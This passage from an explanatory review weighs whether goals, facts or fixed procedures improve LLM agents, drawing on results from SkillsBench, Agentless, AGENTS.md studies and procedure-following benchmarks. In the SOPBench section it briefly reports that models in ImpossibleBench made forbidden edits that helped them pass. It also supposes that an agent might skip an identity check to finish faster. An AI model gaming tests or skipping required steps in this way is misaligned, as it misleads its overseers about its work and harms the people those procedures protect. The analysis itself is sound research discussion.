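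The formula assumes that mistakes at a given step are independent. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examine a case where they aren't. Unlike Shojaee and colleagues, they gave the models a method that determines each move, the best strategy for Checker Jumping. Most moves were easy, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead produces the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead less than 2%.

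The difficult moves differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction that the model can detect. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), whereas with one move per prompt it failed on puzzles with more than 11 (143 moves). GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make before starting a new prompt than when it made one at a time. Dividing a procedure into the smallest possible steps can therefore remove information that a model needs to detect its mistakes.

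These results concern exact methods for artificial puzzles, and most of the models date from 2025. Newer models may not collapse until the puzzles are larger, as the planning scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest. But errors still accumulate even when accuracy per step is higher. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

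### Fixed pipelines in software repair

A programmer can also fix the order of the stages and let a model do the work within each one, much like an HTN method. *Agentless* (2024) tested this on repairing faults in real software. Its program always prompts the model to find the faulty code, then write a repair, then check it. The model never chooses the next step, whereas a coding agent decides which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop.

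The fixed pipeline repaired 96 of 300 faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, at $0.70 per problem. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time, including the agents. The models of 2024 often chose their next action badly, so a sensible fixed order could prevent mistakes. But the systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the search. It is also weak evidence about agents that use the much stronger models of 2026.

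A fair comparison would have to use the same model throughout and change only who chooses the stages. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's score can also depend on its harness, the program that connects it to files, commands and other tools. With the same written guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the tests in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. For GPT-5.5, the difference between OpenHands and another harness was less than one point. All of these systems let the model choose its own actions, so an eight-point gap between a pipeline and an agent could come from the software alone.

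### Skills written by experts

*SkillsBench* mainly studies the guidance itself. A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a type of task, and sometimes programs, templates, examples or reference material. Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, such as analysing scientific data, detecting network intrusions and preparing office documents. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, and a program checked the results.

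The researchers tried to keep answers out of the skills. People had to write each skill for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, and automated checks looked for file names, numbers or commands that would reveal a solution. The task description never specified which skill to use, so the agent had to find it.

On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skills also helped cheaper models catch up with more expensive ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash with skills passed 44.7% of the tests, compared with 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 without skills in the same harness.

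| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |
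| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 |

Li and colleagues think that skills help most with specialised methods that are rare in the models' training data. This fits the small gains in software and mathematics, which the models know well. It also fits a test in which agents wrote their own skills before using them. In the three combinations tested, agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with their own skills than with none, and 18 to 25 points higher with skills written by experts. If having written steps were enough, the agents' own steps should have helped too.

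The comparison is imperfect because writing skills took effort away from the task, and the agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written. Other skills contained mistakes stated confidently. The experts' skills also came with programs and reference material, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of those facts and tools.

The average gain probably overstates how much skills help with ordinary work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Scores from different versions of the benchmark are also not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those have changed.

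Li and colleagues found that focused skills with at most three modules worked better than larger or exhaustive collections. Agents usually opened the skills for their task, so most remaining failures happened after they had the guidance. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points although it had the most room to improve. It may have been unable to carry out the instructions, but its pass rate alone can't show whether it misunderstood them, ignored them or failed at a part they didn't cover.

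### Instructions for a whole project

Developers of models and coding agents recommend that programmers add a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to their projects. The file contains background and instructions for any agent that works on the code, such as how to run the tests. This recommendation is not based on a controlled experiment.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested instruction files with several coding agents on two sets of repair tasks. The agents followed the instructions well and tested and explored the code more thoroughly, but the files did not significantly improve their success rate. This is probably because the agents could already find most of what they needed in the code, and the extra testing and exploration did not lead them to better repairs. Unreliable execution is not a convincing explanation, since the agents did what the files asked.

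The courier example shows how this can happen. The robot can follow "Check every road before you leave" perfectly, but doing so changes nothing if it already has an up-to-date map. "The customer's doorbell is broken, so knock" is more useful because the robot could not have worked it out from the map. A skill for a specialised scientific task is more likely to contain such information than a general file about a software project whose code the agent can read. However, the two kinds of guidance were tested in different experiments with different tasks, so their effects are not directly comparable.

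How an agent receives a file may also matter. In one condition of *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), the agent got all of AGENTS.md at the start. In another, it got a hint to look things up in a set of documents when it needed them. The researchers removed the original file from the project in every condition so that the agent could not get the same information from it. However, the documents matched AGENTS.md for only one project. For the others, they were a broader, program-generated wiki, so a difference between the conditions could come from the content, the delivery or both.

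### Detailed prompts for stronger models

If restricting search is the problem, detailed instructions should become less useful as models improve, because the model's own choices get better while the instructions stay the same. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) claims that detailed, structured prompts stop helping once a model is capable enough, a reversal it calls the "Prompting Inversion", and that a good prompt for GPT-4o is therefore not necessarily a good one for the newer GPT-5. It suggests that rules about how to reason interfere with reasoning patterns the stronger model has already learned, and compares this to human experts, who can perform worse when they have to follow explicit rules step by step.

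The comparison with human experts suggests that detailed prompts hurt the stronger model by restricting it, but is not evidence that they do. A detailed prompt could also do worse because the model interprets a rule too literally, because the rule is wrong for some questions, or because the longer prompt distracts the model. Researchers could test whether restriction is the cause by making the same advice optional. If the stronger model does well when it may ignore the rules and badly when it must follow them, the restriction is probably responsible.

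The results from *SkillsBench* do not support a general rule that stronger models need less guidance. GPT-5.5 scored highest without skills, yet skills still raised its score by 15.8 points in one harness and 19.7 in another. In OpenHands, the gain fell from 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 for Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 for MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 for M3. A better model has less to learn from some instructions, but may be better at using those that contain something new.

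The claims that detailed instructions help and that they don't can both be true if they refer to different kinds of instructions. A prompt that tells a model how to reason about a familiar question mostly limits its choices. A skill that explains how specialists process a particular type of data can add knowledge while leaving many choices open. Both can be detailed, so the amount of detail in a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will help.

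### When the procedure is part of the job

In all these experiments, the method was only a means to a correct answer. In many jobs, though, the instructor also wants the procedure followed. For example, a shop may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity, check the date of purchase and then pay the refund. An agent that paid the right customer without confirming their identity would pass a test that checks only the final state, even though it broke the procedure.

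*SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures, the written routines that organisations use for recurring work, while using software tools. It criticises earlier benchmarks for mainly checking whether agents complete a task and overlooking whether they follow the required routine. A separate benchmark, *SOP-Bench* (2025), uses complex industrial procedures.

A benchmark of this kind can show that an agent left out a step, but explaining why requires further evidence. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had nothing to gain from a wrong move, so their mistakes were probably slips. The forbidden edits in ImpossibleBench, by contrast, helped the models pass. An agent that skips an identity check may have lost track of the procedure or found a faster way to finish. Better memory would help in the first case, and a score that no longer rewards the shortcut would help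 in the second.

### Separating the three explanations

To separate missing knowledge, restricted search and unreliable execution, an experimenter could test the same model on the same tasks under four conditions. The courier's results might look like this:

| Condition | What the model receives | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get to G within 10 minutes" | 40% |
| Goal and facts | The same, plus travel times and closures | 65% |
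| Goal, facts and steps | The same, plus a route that it must follow | 55% |
| Steps run by a program | Nothing, since an ordinary program carries out the route | 80% |

In this invented example, adding the facts to the goal raises the model's score from 40% to 65%. The steps are good, because a program that follows them exactly scores 80%. But the model follows them so badly that it scores only 55%, 10 points less than with the facts alone. An experimenter who tested only the goal alone and the full set of instructions would see a rise from 40% to 55% and might recommend the steps, although this model does better without them.

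If the program had scored only 50%, the steps themselves would be worse than the model's own search, and following them more reliably would not make them better than the facts alone. The experimenter could then offer the steps as optional advice and test whether the model ignores them when they are wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues compared the goal alone with the goal and an algorithm, and Lawsen's request for a program came close to the last condition. Together, these results suggest that the models executed procedures unreliably, because they could write a correct procedure but could not carry it out by hand. *SkillsBench* compares the goal alone with the goal plus a package of facts, steps and tools, with no condition in between. The skills that agents wrote for themselves failed, which suggests that knowledge matters, but a version of each skill with the facts and without the steps would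 test this more directly.

The last condition works only if an ordinary program can carry out the steps. A program can follow "drive to B", but not "discard studies with weak methods" unless somebody defines a weak method. A skilled person could carry out instructions like that instead, but might correct mistakes in them without noticing.
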